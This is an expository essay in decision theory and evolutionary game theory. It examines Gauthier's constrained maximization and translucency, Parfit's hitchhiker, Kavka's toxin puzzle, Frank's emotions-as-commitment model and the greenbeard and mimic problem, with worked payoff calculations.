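The table shows that constrained maximizers need very accurate detection when they are rare. If they make up only 1 percent of the population, they need to be right more than 99 percent of the time. Solving the formula for their share of the population shows that, at accuracy *a*, constraint is the better strategy when this share is above (1 − *a*)/(2*a* − 1). That threshold is an eighth at 90 percent accuracy, a third at 80 percent, and three quarters at 70 percent.

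If people copied whichever type was doing better, a population would therefore move away from this threshold until either everyone was constrained or nobody was. In Frank's model, the population settles at a mixture of types instead because of the scrutiny cost. Gauthier's condition has no such cost, and *p* and *q* do not change with the number of cheats.

A constrained maximizer who knows that people like her are rare can at least avoid losing to cheats. If 10 people in 100 are constrained and accuracy is 80 percent, someone who looks constrained has only a 31 percent chance of being so, and cooperating with them would bring her at most 0.205 on average. She gets 0.333 without cooperation and cooperates only if she expects more, so she defects. She then does only as well as the cheats around her, so her disposition has no advantage that could help it spread.

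A constrained maximizer may be able to do better by being more selective, because Gauthier's condition depends on the ratio of *p* to *q*, not on the overall share of correct judgments. In Frank's example of a noisy marker, scores follow bell curves, with honest people averaging 60 and dishonest people 40. Suppose everyone treats a score above some cutoff as a sign of constraint. With a cutoff of 50, 84 percent of constrained maximizers pass, as do 16 percent of straightforward ones. The ratio is then 5.3, well below the 11 required when *r* is 0.1. With a cutoff of 60, only half of the constrained maximizers pass, but only 2.3 percent of the straightforward ones do, and the ratio rises to 22. Constraint is then the better strategy, even though constrained maximizers miss three quarters of their chances to cooperate with each other.

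Gauthier advises people to get better at detecting sincerity. He says that those who neglect this ability won't benefit from constraint. Constraint may then seem irrational, but he thinks the real mistake is "the failure to cultivate or exercise the ability to detect others' sincerity or insincerity." This makes translucency partly a skill, but it doesn't show that people can improve that skill enough to benefit from constraint.

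*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* argues that skill at reading dispositions may not be enough, because each player must also know how skilled the other is, know that the other knows this, and so on. For example, two constrained maximizers might both be excellent judges of character but each think the other is a poor one. Each correctly sees that the other is constrained but expects the other to misread her and defect, so both defect.

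### Dispositions that Gauthier leaves out

Gauthier's condition shows at most when it is better to be constrained than to be a straightforward maximizer. A third disposition might do better than either. The philosopher Peter Danielson proposed one he calls reciprocal cooperation. A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with someone who will cooperate if she does and defect if she doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with constrained maximization when players can see each other's strategies. The two do equally well against constrained maximizers, reciprocal cooperators and people who always defect. But a reciprocal cooperator exploits anyone who cooperates unconditionally, getting 1 where a constrained maximizer gets *u″*.

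This makes no difference if there are no unconditional cooperators. But once cheats are rare, little stops people from cooperating unconditionally, because constrained maximizers treat them as well as they treat each other. With the payoffs of 1/3 and 2/3, if unconditional cooperators made up a tenth of the population, reciprocal cooperators would average about 0.03 more than constrained maximizers. This advantage is small, but someone choosing a disposition purely for its benefits would have no reason to turn it down.

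Danielson treats players as computer programs that can read and run one another, which reveals a problem with full transparency. If each program cooperates only if the other would, the first runs the second to find out, the second runs the first, and neither ever makes a move. Danielson wrote approximate versions of constrained maximization and reciprocal cooperation that cooperate with copies of themselves, although his constrained maximizer still can't deal with every possible partner. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* argues that complete transparency of decision procedures is logically inconsistent, but that a model of partial transparency is consistent and can produce conditional cooperation. If so, translucency is more than a concession to human limitations, since full transparency may not make sense.

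Gauthier also considers accepting any deal that is better than no cooperation, however unfair. He calls this broad compliance, and he calls insisting on nearly fair and optimal terms narrow compliance. A person whom others know to be broadly compliant would get poor offers, like the responder in the ultimatum game who accepts 1 euro. If she would get 1/3 without cooperating, others can offer her 0.34 and keep the rest of the gain. Gauthier therefore thinks narrow compliance is better. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found a problem with his definition of narrow compliance. In *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, Koons (1994) tries to solve it with a friendly amendment.

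A straightforward maximizer might also learn to look constrained. *Deception and Reasons to Be Moral* (Sayre-McCord 1989) examines the problem of deception. The probabilities *p* and *q* are averages, but people deciding what sort of person to be should use their own chances. Suppose again that half the population is constrained and that accuracy is 80 percent, so constrained maximizers average 0.413. A gifted liar whom they catch only 60 percent of the time would average 0.44, so the condition can fail for him even when it holds for most people.

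### Cheats whom nobody can exclude

Constrained maximizers do better in these calculations because they can cooperate with each other and refuse to cooperate with cheats. In larger groups, they may be unable to do both. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which Row and Column are constrained maximizers and everyone knows that Level is a straightforward maximizer. If Row and Column cooperate, they get 3 each even though Level defects. If either stopped cooperating, the other would stop too, and they would get only 2 each.

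So Row and Column are right to continue, and Level does better by benefiting from their cooperation without contributing than he would by joining in. A sea wall that protects three farms but that two farmers can afford to build would have this structure. Sobel's example refutes Gauthier's claim that arrangements which fail to exclude straightforward maximizers will collapse and leave no benefits to share. Better detection would not help Row and Column, because they already know exactly what Level is like.

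### Choosing a disposition when others are choosing too

Gauthier imagines a person who chooses a disposition while taking everyone else's as given. Sobel asks what happens if other people's dispositions depend on hers. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning applies only to a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. He finds that two rational actors facing each other will both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

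Gauthier's formula shows one reason this is difficult. Suppose two people each choose a disposition before they meet, the payoffs are again 1/3 and 2/3, and each reads the other with 80 percent accuracy. The first person's expected payoffs are as follows.

| First person's disposition | If the other is constrained | If the other is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 0.547 | 0.280 |
| Straightforward | 0.440 | 0.333 |

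It is best to choose the same disposition as the other person, whether constrained or straightforward. The choice of disposition is therefore a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each will hunt the stag only if confident enough that the other will. Here the first person should choose constraint if the chance that the other will do so is more than one third, the same threshold as for the share of constrained maximizers in a population.

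This degree of translucency therefore gives two people a way to cooperate, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. If each thinks the other has only a one in four chance of choosing constraint, both will choose to be straightforward, even though they could read each other well enough to do better.

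## Is it rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to have?

Suppose people read each other well enough to meet Gauthier's condition, so a selfish person does better by becoming a constrained maximizer. She becomes one, meets another, and they agree to cooperate. Her partner does his part first. She has now gained everything her disposition can bring her, and acting on it would only leave her worse off. The trustee holding the 6 euros is in the same position. It was in her interest to be someone who returns 4 of them, but that doesn't yet show that returning them is rational.

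### From the disposition to the act

Gauthier's premise is that if a fully rational person's "dispositions to choose are rational then surely her choices are also rational." Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls this the Inheritance Principle, because the act inherits its rationality from the disposition. For Gauthier, a disposition is rational if no other would lead to choices with a higher expected payoff. On this view, the trustee acts rationally when she returns the money, even though keeping it would make her 4 euros richer.

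Without this premise, Gauthier has shown only that a person can benefit from becoming someone who sometimes acts irrationally. The philosopher Derek Parfit accepts this description. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he discusses the theory that the rational act is always the one that makes the agent's own life go best. He grants that people who follow this theory may do worse than others, because nobody will make certain agreements with them. But by the theory's own standard, they should then acquire a different disposition if they can. Acquiring a disposition and later acting on it are separate acts, so Parfit sees no contradiction in calling the first rational and the second irrational.

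One of his examples, taken from Schelling, involves a drug that makes people behave randomly for a short time. If someone is about to threaten you to get something you value, taking the drug is rational, because threats don't work on a person who can't respond to them. But that doesn't make what you do under its influence rational.

Darwall points out that Gauthier can agree about the drug, because Gauthier's premise is about dispositions to follow a principle of choice, and a drugged person isn't following one. But Parfit has a more general objection. If the self-interest theory is true, constrained acts are irrational, since that follows from the theory. If it is false, the fact that it implies we should become constrained maximizers is no evidence that constrained acts are rational.

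Darwall thinks Gauthier can escape this dilemma by saying that rationality belongs to dispositions first, and to acts only because of the dispositions they express. Gauthier then doesn't need a theory of rational acts to recommend the disposition. But Darwall sees a tension in this reply, because Gauthier judges dispositions by how much utility they bring. If utility makes a disposition rational, it is hard to see why it shouldn't also make an act rational, and by that standard the trustee should keep the money.

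### The toxin puzzle

Returning the money benefits the trustor, which may influence how people judge the case. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983), drinking the toxin benefits nobody. An eccentric billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, and you will know whether you have the money before the time comes to drink. *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (Levy 2009) has a brain scanner check your intention, so you can't bluff.

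Kavka argues that you can't win the money, even though many people would drink the toxin for $1 million. You know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon, drinking will have no effect on whether you get paid, so you will have no good reason to drink and a strong reason not to. If people can't intend to do what they believe they will have no good reason to do, you can't form the intention to drink.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, replies that it is rational to drink the toxin. He imagines that you could spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of your intention, the $1 million would be worth a bad night and a day's illness. Simply deciding to drink would be better still, because you would avoid the bad night. On Kavka's view, your own rationality prevents you from doing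 this. Gauthier thinks we should reject an account of rationality with that result if another is available.

The couch example shows only that it is worth being made to drink, which Kavka could accept, and not that someone who is free to leave the vial alone should drink from it. Levy argues that a rational intention doesn't make the act rational. You have a reason to form the intention because it wins $1 million, but drinking wins nothing. Having formed the intention in your own interest doesn't give you a reason to drink either, because you are now better off not drinking.

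Gauthier answers this kind of objection by looking at which courses of action a person can choose as a whole. You can sincerely intend to drink and later change your mind, but you can't plan that tonight, because if you plan not to drink, you don't intend to drink. Your options tonight are to intend to drink and do so, or to do neither. Gauthier seems right about tonight's choice, but by tomorrow the intention is in the past and you can only choose whether to drink. He and his critics disagree about which of these choices should determine whether drinking is rational, and the toxin puzzle alone doesn't settle that.

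The puzzle also remains when the detector is less accurate. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) gives the billionaire a lie detector that can make mistakes. According to Wapner, current estimates are that methods such as polygraphs and brain imaging are 70 to 80 percent accurate for both true and false statements. Suppose the accuracy is 75 percent and you would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness. Intending to drink and then drinking is worth $740,000 on average, while pretending to have the intention is worth $250,000. A sincere intention is therefore valuable even if the detector is fairly poor. But Wapner concludes that the action his model suggests is irrational, and that the model is therefore useless to a rational player.

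### How Gauthier revised his view

*Assure and Threaten* also changes the bridging premise. Gauthier now asks which way of deliberating makes a person's life go best, counting the acts it makes possible as well as those it leads to. In his example, two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart. The first needs help now and could return it next week, but he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he doesn't have to worry about his reputation. If he judges each act only by its consequences, he won't return the help. His neighbor knows this, so both harvest alone. They would both be better off if the first farmer deliberated in a way that let him give a sincere assurance.

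Under Gauthier's revised test, a person should keep a commitment if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never made it. The farmer passes because exchanging help is better for him than harvesting alone. The trustee passes because she ends up with 2 euros instead of none. The person who drinks the toxin also passes, because she is ill for a day but $1 million richer.

Threats usually fail this test. In another of Gauthier's examples, a farmer threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane if his neighbor stops helping. If the neighbor stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the farmer without a usable lane. Without the threat, he would have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers. Similarly, if the responder in the ultimatum game rejects an offer of 1 euro, she gets nothing, whereas without her commitment she would have had the euro.

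Gauthier also holds that a rational person can't sincerely intend to do something she knows will be irrational. So she can't sincerely make a threat that she knows would be irrational to carry out. He previously defended the rationality of deterrence but now accepts that his defense was mistaken.

Some promises fail the test too. Suppose exchanging help has an 80 percent chance of being worth 8 to the first farmer and a 20 percent chance of being worth nothing, while harvesting alone is worth 5. Promising to return help is worth 6.4 on average, so he would like to make the promise. But if he is unlucky, keeping it leaves him with 0 instead of 5, and under the test he may break it. His neighbor gets 10 if he returns the help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 if she never helps him. An 80 percent chance of 10 is worth only 8 to her, so she doesn't help.

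Gauthier solves this by applying the test to policies. A firm may lose money by retaliating against one competitor's price cut but still gain from a policy of retaliation, because the policy deters other price cuts. Similarly, suppose a responder with a policy of rejecting offers of 1 euro plays against ten proposers. Nine of them offer her 2 euros because of her policy, and the tenth offers 1. If she rejects the tenth offer, she ends up with 18 euros, compared with 10 if everyone had offered her 1 euro and she had accepted. She is better off with the policy, so by Gauthier's test it is rational for her to reject the tenth offer.

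Gauthier still rules out what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would lose a person more if carried out than the policy could gain her. She might benefit from being able to make such a threat, but she can't sincerely make it if she is rational. Gauthier therefore admits that he hasn't entirely closed the gap between what would benefit a person and what she can rationally do. Expectations change over time, and no account of reasons can guarantee that a person's acts will look best from every point in her life.

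Roh (2005) argues in *Is the Disposition of Constrained Maximization Chosen Rationally?* that Gauthier's attempts to justify constraint fail as long as he thinks of rationality as maximizing. Gauthier eventually gave up that idea. In "Twenty-Five On" and *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), he argues that rational people do their part in an agreed Pareto-optimal outcome, rather than simply choosing the best reply to what others do. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. A review of *Rational Deliberation*, a collection of his essays, quotes his conclusion that a theory based on cooperation should replace the orthodox one.

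Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is not Pareto-optimal, so people who are rational in this sense can agree to cooperate and then do so. Gauthier no longer has to argue that cooperating is rational because it comes from a disposition that maximizes utility. But he originally tried to answer the Foole while keeping the link between rationality and self-interest. In his later theory, he rejects the Foole's self-interested standard for judging acts, and the Foole may see no reason to accept a new one.

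### Changing what the agent wants

Another way to close the gap is to say that the person who keeps her commitment is doing what she prefers. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, describes a resolute person, who makes a plan and follows it. In his view she isn't really constrained, because she never acts against her preferences among the actions open to her. These preferences depend on her plan as well as on how she ranks the outcomes considered separately. If she had resolved to drink the toxin, for example, she would still think being well was better than being ill, but she would prefer to drink because it was part of her plan.

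McClennen argues that it can be useful, and therefore rational, to have preferences that depend on context in this way. This fits how people talk about resolve. But in the toxin puzzle, intending to drink the toxin would also be useful, and that didn't seem enough to produce the intention. McClennen still has to explain how making a plan changes what a person prefers to do.

In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh (1991) agrees that preferences have to change, and explains why a disposition alone isn't enough. Once the other player has cooperated, a disposition to defect is the most profitable one to have. A person who adopted a disposition to cooperate because it was profitable therefore now has a reason to abandon it. Gauthier could say that the disposition is irrevocable, but then it forces her to cooperate without giving her a reason to.

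MacIntosh proposes that a person facing a prisoner's dilemma should acquire a preference for cooperating with people who have a similar preference. The person's original preferences support this change because it leads others to cooperate with her. Afterwards, she cooperates because she wants to. Darwall likewise notes that a sufficiently strong preference for keeping agreements could win others' cooperation without requiring a new theory of rationality.

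Once her partner has cooperated, she no longer has the preferences that would recommend changing back to her original ones. If she now wants to cooperate, she has a reason not to become someone who would defect. For MacIntosh, a set of preferences is rational if no other set would do more to satisfy it. A disposition that leaves her original preferences in place is not protected from revision in this way, because those preferences still favor defection.

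The new preferences have to be fairly specific. Suppose two people simply come to prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting each other. In MacIntosh's example, each values mutual cooperation at 40, exploiting the other at 30, mutual defection at 20 and being exploited at 10. If they choose in secret and each thinks there is an even chance that the other will cooperate, cooperating and defecting both have an expected value of 25, so their preferences give them no reason to choose one over the other.

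To solve this problem, MacIntosh makes the preferences depend on the partner. Above all, his agent wants to defect against people who will probably defect and against people who cooperate or defect unconditionally. Next, she wants mutual cooperation, and then to cooperate with people who share these priorities. When she meets someone like herself, she has a reason to cooperate even if the choices are secret. But like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, she exploits people who cooperate unconditionally, so she is not very moral in the ordinary sense.

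### Frank's route, and whether it is really different

Frank's theory also closes the gap by changing what people want, but they don't have to decide to change, because evolution or upbringing has already given them feelings such as guilt. A trustee who would feel guilty enough about keeping the 4 euros returns them because she prefers to. Frank doesn't need the bridging premise, and he avoids MacIntosh's difficulty that people can't easily decide what to want.

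The gap can still reappear if guilt works only as a penalty. With a pill that prevented guilt, the trustee could keep the 6 euros and enjoy them. If she objects only to the unpleasant feeling, she should take the pill, just as a dieter might take one to stop feeling hungry. But if she cares about keeping her promise, she will refuse, because the pill would make her do something she doesn't want to do. Frank's comparison between guilt and hunger fits the first case better, while his remarks about sympathy fit the second. Feelings protect a partner best when they involve caring about the partner or the promise, not just about one's own discomfort.

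In *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, Ross and Dumouchel (2004) argue that Frank has not avoided Gauthier's problems, because his theory, especially in its later versions, relies on a form of constrained maximization. They also accept Ken Binmore's criticism that nobody can make consistent mathematical sense of games in which players can be constrained maximizers. Game theorists normally treat payoffs as including everything that matters to a player's choice, so a player who cooperates because she prefers to was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

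In Frank's prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player gets 6 for exploiting a cooperator, 4 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. If guilt reduces the payoff from exploiting a cooperator by 3, that payoff falls to 3, which is less than the 4 for mutual cooperation. The game is then an assurance game, or stag hunt, as described earlier. Each player will want to cooperate if the chance that the other will cooperate is above two thirds.

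Ross and Dumouchel think Frank's model is mistaken, but they accept that emotions can serve as commitment devices in assurance games, though not in prisoner's dilemmas. In their view, emotions are social signals rather than inner states. The meaning of these signals depends on cultural conventions, and people use them to coordinate on which game they are playing.

Frank could probably accept the point about assurance games without giving up much of his theory. His evolutionary argument requires a prisoner's dilemma in material payoffs, because these determine which type becomes more common. But the same encounter can be an assurance game in what the players want, since a choice can bring a person 6 units of wealth but only 3 of satisfaction without contradiction. He would find it harder to accept that emotions aren't inner states, because his theory depends on outward signs of those states.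 Frank defended the idea of sincerity detection in the same issue of *Rationality and Society*, and Ross and Dumouchel continued the exchange in *Sincerity is Just Consistency* (2004).

### Parfit's hitchhiker with an imperfect driver

Another of Parfit's examples concerns both how well others can read a person and what that person should do afterwards. A traveler is stranded in the desert with no money on him. A selfish driver offers to take him to town if he will pay once they get there, but the driver can't force him to pay later. The traveler can't lie convincingly, so the driver will leave him behind unless he really is going to pay.

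Suppose instead that the driver correctly reads whether a traveler will pay with probability *a*, and takes only those who seem to be payers. Being rescued is worth *L*, paying costs *c*, and being left in the desert is worth 0. A payer gets a ride if the driver reads him correctly, so his expected payoff is *a*(*L* − *c*). A nonpayer gets one if the driver misreads him, which gives him (1 − *a*)*L*. It is therefore better to be a payer if

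*a* > *L*/(2*L* − *c*).

If rescue is worth $1,000,000 and the ride costs $1,000, the accuracy *a* only has to be above 50.03 percent for payers to do better on average. At 99 percent accuracy, payers average $989,010 and nonpayers $10,000. The required accuracy rises as the price approaches the value of rescue.

| Cost of paying | Accuracy must exceed |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 50.03% |
| $100,000 | 52.6% |
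| $500,000 | 66.7% |
| $900,000 | 90.9% |

These figures assume that the driver acts on his reading, which he might have no reason to do if it is barely better than a guess. Suppose that half of all travelers are payers, the price is $1,000 and his accuracy is 50.03 percent. He can expect $500.30 from someone who looks like a payer and $499.70 from someone who doesn't, so his reading should affect his decision only if the trip costs him between those two amounts. If it costs him less, he should take everyone, and being a payer has no advantage. If it costs him more, he should take no one. With 80 percent accuracy, the range widens to between $200 and $800.

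Now suppose the driver has taken the traveler to town and is waiting for his money. Three theories of rational choice apply to the traveler's decision about whether to pay.

Causal decision theory recommends the act that will have the best effects. The driver has already rescued the traveler, and paying can't change that. The only effect of paying would be to cost the traveler $1,000, so the theory recommends that he keep the money.

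Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, given what the agent already knows. In the desert, learning that he was going to pay would have been good news for the traveler, because drivers usually rescue people who will pay. But in town he already knows that he is safe, so all he would learn from paying is that he is about to be $1,000 poorer. Evidential decision theory therefore also recommends keeping the money.

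Functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats a decision as the output of a procedure and recommends the output that would have the best results wherever that procedure has an influence. Here the procedure influences both what the traveler does in town and what the driver saw in the desert. A procedure that leads travelers to keep the money in town would also make most of them look like nonpayers in the desert. The theory therefore evaluates the choice as if the traveler didn't yet know that he was safe. Paying then has an expected value of $989,010, compared with $10,000 for keeping the money, so the theory recommends paying. If the driver's accuracy were below 50.03 percent, it would recommend keeping the money.

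A traveler who follows causal or evidential decision theory could foresee all this and, while still in the desert, would want to bind himself to pay. This fits Parfit's claim that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. Functional decision theory removes the need for binding, as Gauthier hoped to do, but without relying on an earlier intention or assurance. Under this theory, the traveler should pay because the driver's reading of him depended on how he would decide. Someone who thinks it is irrational to drink the toxin can object on the same grounds that the traveler is paying for a rescue he already has.

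This argument for paying also depends on what the driver noticed about the traveler. Suppose the driver picked him up because people with his accent usually pay. The traveler would have had the same accent whatever he was going to decide in town, so according to functional decision theory he should keep the money. If the driver had instead noticed signs of a conscience, and cheating would make the traveler feel worse than losing $1,000, the traveler should pay according to all three theories.

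## What stops cheats from faking the signs?

In the last version of the hitchhiker's story, the driver looked for signs of a conscience. A traveler who showed those signs without having a conscience would get the ride and keep his $1,000, doing better than both the honest traveler and the obvious cheat. He would be a mimic, an agent that shows the marker of a cooperator and then cheats. Frank has to explain why mimics haven't replaced the honest people they resemble.

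### The green beard

Evolutionary biologists encountered this problem before Frank did. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton imagined a gene, or a cluster of closely linked genes, that gives its carriers a conspicuous feature, lets them recognize it in others, and makes them help anyone who has it, to their own detriment. Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as an example of the feature, and such genes are now called greenbeards. *The greenbeard effect* (Gardner, 2019) describes this as one of three basic mechanisms of kin selection. In the other two, animals help close relatives, either because they recognize them or because relatives tend to live nearby. Greenbeard carriers don't have to be close relatives to help each other, because the feature shows who has the gene.

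In *Greenbeards*, Gardner and West (2010) calculate when selection favors such a gene. Carriers help only other carriers, which lowers their fitness by *c*, and the help they get in return raises it by *b*. If a share *p* of the population carries the gene, each carrier gains *p*(*b* − *c*) on average, which is positive whenever *b* is greater than *c*. Frank's prisoner's dilemma fits this pattern, because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 4, whatever the partner does. If recognition is free, honest people therefore gain 2*p* on average from each other, and honesty can spread even when it is rare.

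Suppose a mutation removes the kindness and leaves the beard. Gardner and West call the result a falsebeard. If a share *F* of the population has beards, true or false, a true greenbeard loses 2 each time it meets one of them, or 2*F* on average. A falsebeard gets the same help and loses nothing, so it is always 2*F* ahead. Gardner and West show that selection favors falsebeards at every frequency if a mutation can separate the beard from the behavior. This holds whether the mutation occurs in the greenbeard gene or elsewhere in the genome.

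Greenbeards exist in nature, but most known examples are microbes. In the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, cells with a particular adhesion gene stick together and form a cooperative fruiting body that excludes cells without it. This signal is hard to fake because a cell has to be sticky to show it. Fire ants have a hostile version, in which workers with one gene variant can smell whether a prospective queen shares it, and decapitate her if she doesn't. Gardner and West suggest that the simpler link between genes and traits in microbes may prevent falsebeards from evolving there. They think greenbeards are unlikely to be important in humans.

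Gardner and West list Frank's 1987 model among several that implicitly rely on a greenbeard. The model leaves out dishonest people who have the same markers as honest people. Gardner and West object that models like this give no reason to think that the same gene, or closely linked genes, produce both the marker and the behavior, or that falsebeards, which have the marker without the behavior, could not arise.

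In Frank's theory, honest people get more deals than obvious cheats and end up richer, so he could answer that their honesty isn't altruism in Hamilton's sense. That classification may be right, but it doesn't explain what stops cheats from faking the signs, since someone who got the same deals without being honest would be richer still.

### Adding a mimic to Frank's model

In Frank's simple model, cooperators who check their partners earn 3 (4 minus 1 for checking), while cheats who can find only each other earn 2. If cooperators choose their partners, a single mimic who passes every check always ends up with a cooperator and earns 6. He has no reason to check, because he will cheat whoever he meets. If faking the marker lowers his payoff by *k*, he nets 6 − *k*, so mimics invade unless *k* is above 3.

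A less gifted mimic might fail some of the checks. Suppose he passes with probability *m*, and otherwise has to deal with another cheat and gets 2. His average is 2 + 4*m* − *k*, which beats the cooperators' 3 if

*m* > (1 + *k*)/4.

| Cost of faking (*k*) | Mimics invade if they pass more often than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | never |

If faking the signs takes no effort, cooperators who catch 70 percent of mimics still cannot keep them out. In this model, honest people get 3 out of a possible 4 and obvious cheats get 2, so a mimic has to succeed only a modest share of the time to do better than both.

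More careful checking can help cooperators, even though it reduces their payoff more. Suppose a quick look at a partner reduces a cooperator's payoff by 0.4 and lets 45 percent of mimics through. Cooperators then earn 3.6 and mimics 3.8, so mimics invade. If a thorough check reduces the payoff by 1 but lets only 20 percent through, cooperators earn 3 and mimics 2.8, so mimics stay out. The cooperators survive, though they earn less than they would with quick checks and no mimics.

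Mimics who pass every check don't lose their advantage as they become more common. If a share *x* of the people who look honest are honest, a cooperator who checks averages 4*x* − 1 and a mimic averages 2 + 4*x* − *k*. The difference between them is 3 − *k* for any *x*. Once mimics make up more than a quarter of the people who look honest, a cooperator earns less by checking and dealing than the 2 she could earn by working alone. If cooperators then stop making deals, looking honest no longer benefits anyone.

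People who show the signs without having the feelings are a problem for Frank by his own standard. In *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?*, Frank (2005) says that economists may add tastes such as a concern for fairness to their models of self-interest only if they can plausibly show that these tastes don't hamper people in competing for resources. A conscience passes this test against people who lack both the feelings and the signs, but it fails against people who have only the signs, unless something keeps them rare.

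### Copying a marker, or keeping it

One of Frank's answers is that a complicated marker would be hard to copy. Natural selection would not favor a harmful first step toward a convincing imitation of sympathy if that step brought no immediate benefit, even if later steps would be useful. He compares the mimic to the viceroy butterfly, which looks like the monarch. The viceroy's ancestors had to develop the monarch's pattern gradually from a different one, and a cheat with a blank face would have to develop an honest-looking face the same way.

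But a human mimic can inherit a working marker from honest parents, and then a mutation only has to remove the honesty. Evolution generally loses traits more easily than it builds them, so Frank's argument addresses the less likely kind of mimic, one that has to evolve the marker from scratch.

Frank also suggests that the honest could keep ahead of cheats because their marker can change too. But a new marker is useless to the first person who has it. At least two unrelated people would need the same new sign, the ability to recognize it and the tendency to cooperate with those who show it. A falsebeard, who shows the sign but doesn't cooperate, benefits immediately. Models of this contest tend to produce long periods of selfishness with short outbreaks of cooperation. Frank's idea is more plausible for culture than for genes, because a group can agree to adopt a new password all at once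 but can't agree to change how its members blush.

Experiments have also raised doubts about Frank's theory. In *Altruists with Green Beards*, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) argue that players in a prisoner's dilemma are predictable because many cooperate if they expect their partner to. Subjects predicted each other's choices better than chance, but selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators, so Fehr and Fischbacher conclude that evolution would favor the selfish. Given Gauthier's condition, we would expect this result if people read each other better than chance but not well enough for the payoffs at stake.

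### One cause for the sign and the act

A better defense of Frank begins with the feelings that his formal model leaves out. In his book, an emotion such as sympathy causes both the honest act and the visible sign:

cooperation ← emotion → sign.

A mutation that made someone less honest would have to do so by weakening the emotion, which would also weaken the sign. The falsebeard never appears, because no mutation can remove the honesty and keep the sign. This reply, which dates from 2021, is called the red-beard explanation to distinguish it from one that links a marker directly to a behavior. The genes involved could be few or many, and scattered across the genome, provided that they influence both the sign and the act through the same emotion.

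The reply also covers a mutation that removes the emotion completely. Someone without the emotion avoids the losses that come with being honest but also lacks the sign, so they are an obvious cheat and earn 2 instead of 3.

Researchers in animal communication call a sign like this an index, meaning that a physical or psychological constraint prevents an animal from faking it. They recognize two other ways signals can stay honest when the sender and receiver have different interests. A signal can be a handicap, which burdens dishonest senders more than honest ones, or receivers can punish senders they catch lying. In the mimic calculation, an index keeps *m* low, a handicap raises *k*, and punishment reduces what a mimic gets when he is caught. If he passes 80 percent of the time and *k* is zero, the penalty has to be above 11, nearly three times the value of an honest deal, to keep him out.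 If he passes half the time, any penalty above 2 is enough. Severe punishment can therefore make up for poor detection, but Frank wanted to explain honesty where nobody would be punished.

The red-beard explanation depends on the link between sign and act being hard to break. The most obvious place it might break is between the emotion and the act. Sympathy for a partner leads to cooperation only if it enters into the decision and outweighs the temptation to cheat. A mutation could reduce sympathy's weight in that decision without affecting the muscles of the face. The diagram rules this out only because it shows no separate steps between the emotion and the cooperation.

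A sign of guilt can also mislead when the guilt is real but too weak to prevent cheating. In Frank's game, cheating a cooperator brings an extra 2, so someone whose guilt feels like a loss of 2.1 stays honest and someone whose guilt feels like a loss of 1.9 cheats. Both have the same emotional mechanism and would look almost the same. Selection could then favor guilt that is just strong enough to show but slightly too weak to prevent cheating. Partners could protect themselves by accepting only people who show much stronger guilt, but they would then turn away many honest people. A larger temptation would raise the same problem at a higher level of guilt.

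Frank's own account of how emotions evolved raises a further difficulty. In its second stage, selection refines the outward signs of emotions, which requires heritable differences in how clearly people showed a given feeling. A mutation that made the sign clearer without strengthening the feeling would have helped anyone slightly less honest than average. Defenders of the red-beard explanation reply that evolution usually modifies existing mechanisms instead of building separate ones, so the parts of the brain that produce the sign probably overlap with those that produce the behavior, and a change to the shared parts would affect both. This is plausible, but overlap only makes it less likely that a mutation would change the sign alone, and selection would favor any mutation that did.

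The link doesn't have to be perfect either. If faking doesn't lower a person's payoff and scrutiny lowers it by 1, the link is strong enough if mutations that make people dishonest usually damage the sign so badly that fewer than a quarter of the people who have them would pass. We can't learn from an argument about causes whether that is true of human faces. The red-beard explanation is probably Frank's best available answer, but it rests on a claim about how brains work that he and his defenders haven't tested.

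### When others see preferences only some of the time

Economists have studied the same problem more generally, using what they call the indirect evolutionary approach. In these models, people act on their preferences, which may include guilt, spite or a taste for fairness, but their material payoffs determine which preferences spread.

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) models people who are matched at random to play a two-person game, and varies the chance that they see each other's preferences. If players always see each other's preferences, only an efficient outcome can be stable. Universal defection therefore cannot last in Frank's prisoner's dilemma, because two cooperators get 8 between them and two defectors get only 4. If players never see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain materially by changing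 only their own choice. The only Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is universal defection.

These conclusions mostly hold when observation is almost perfect or almost absent, at least for outcomes in which nobody chooses at random. A conscience that others rarely notice therefore can't make universal cooperation stable. But Dekel and colleagues also find that a bad equilibrium may become unstable even if people only rarely see each other's preferences.

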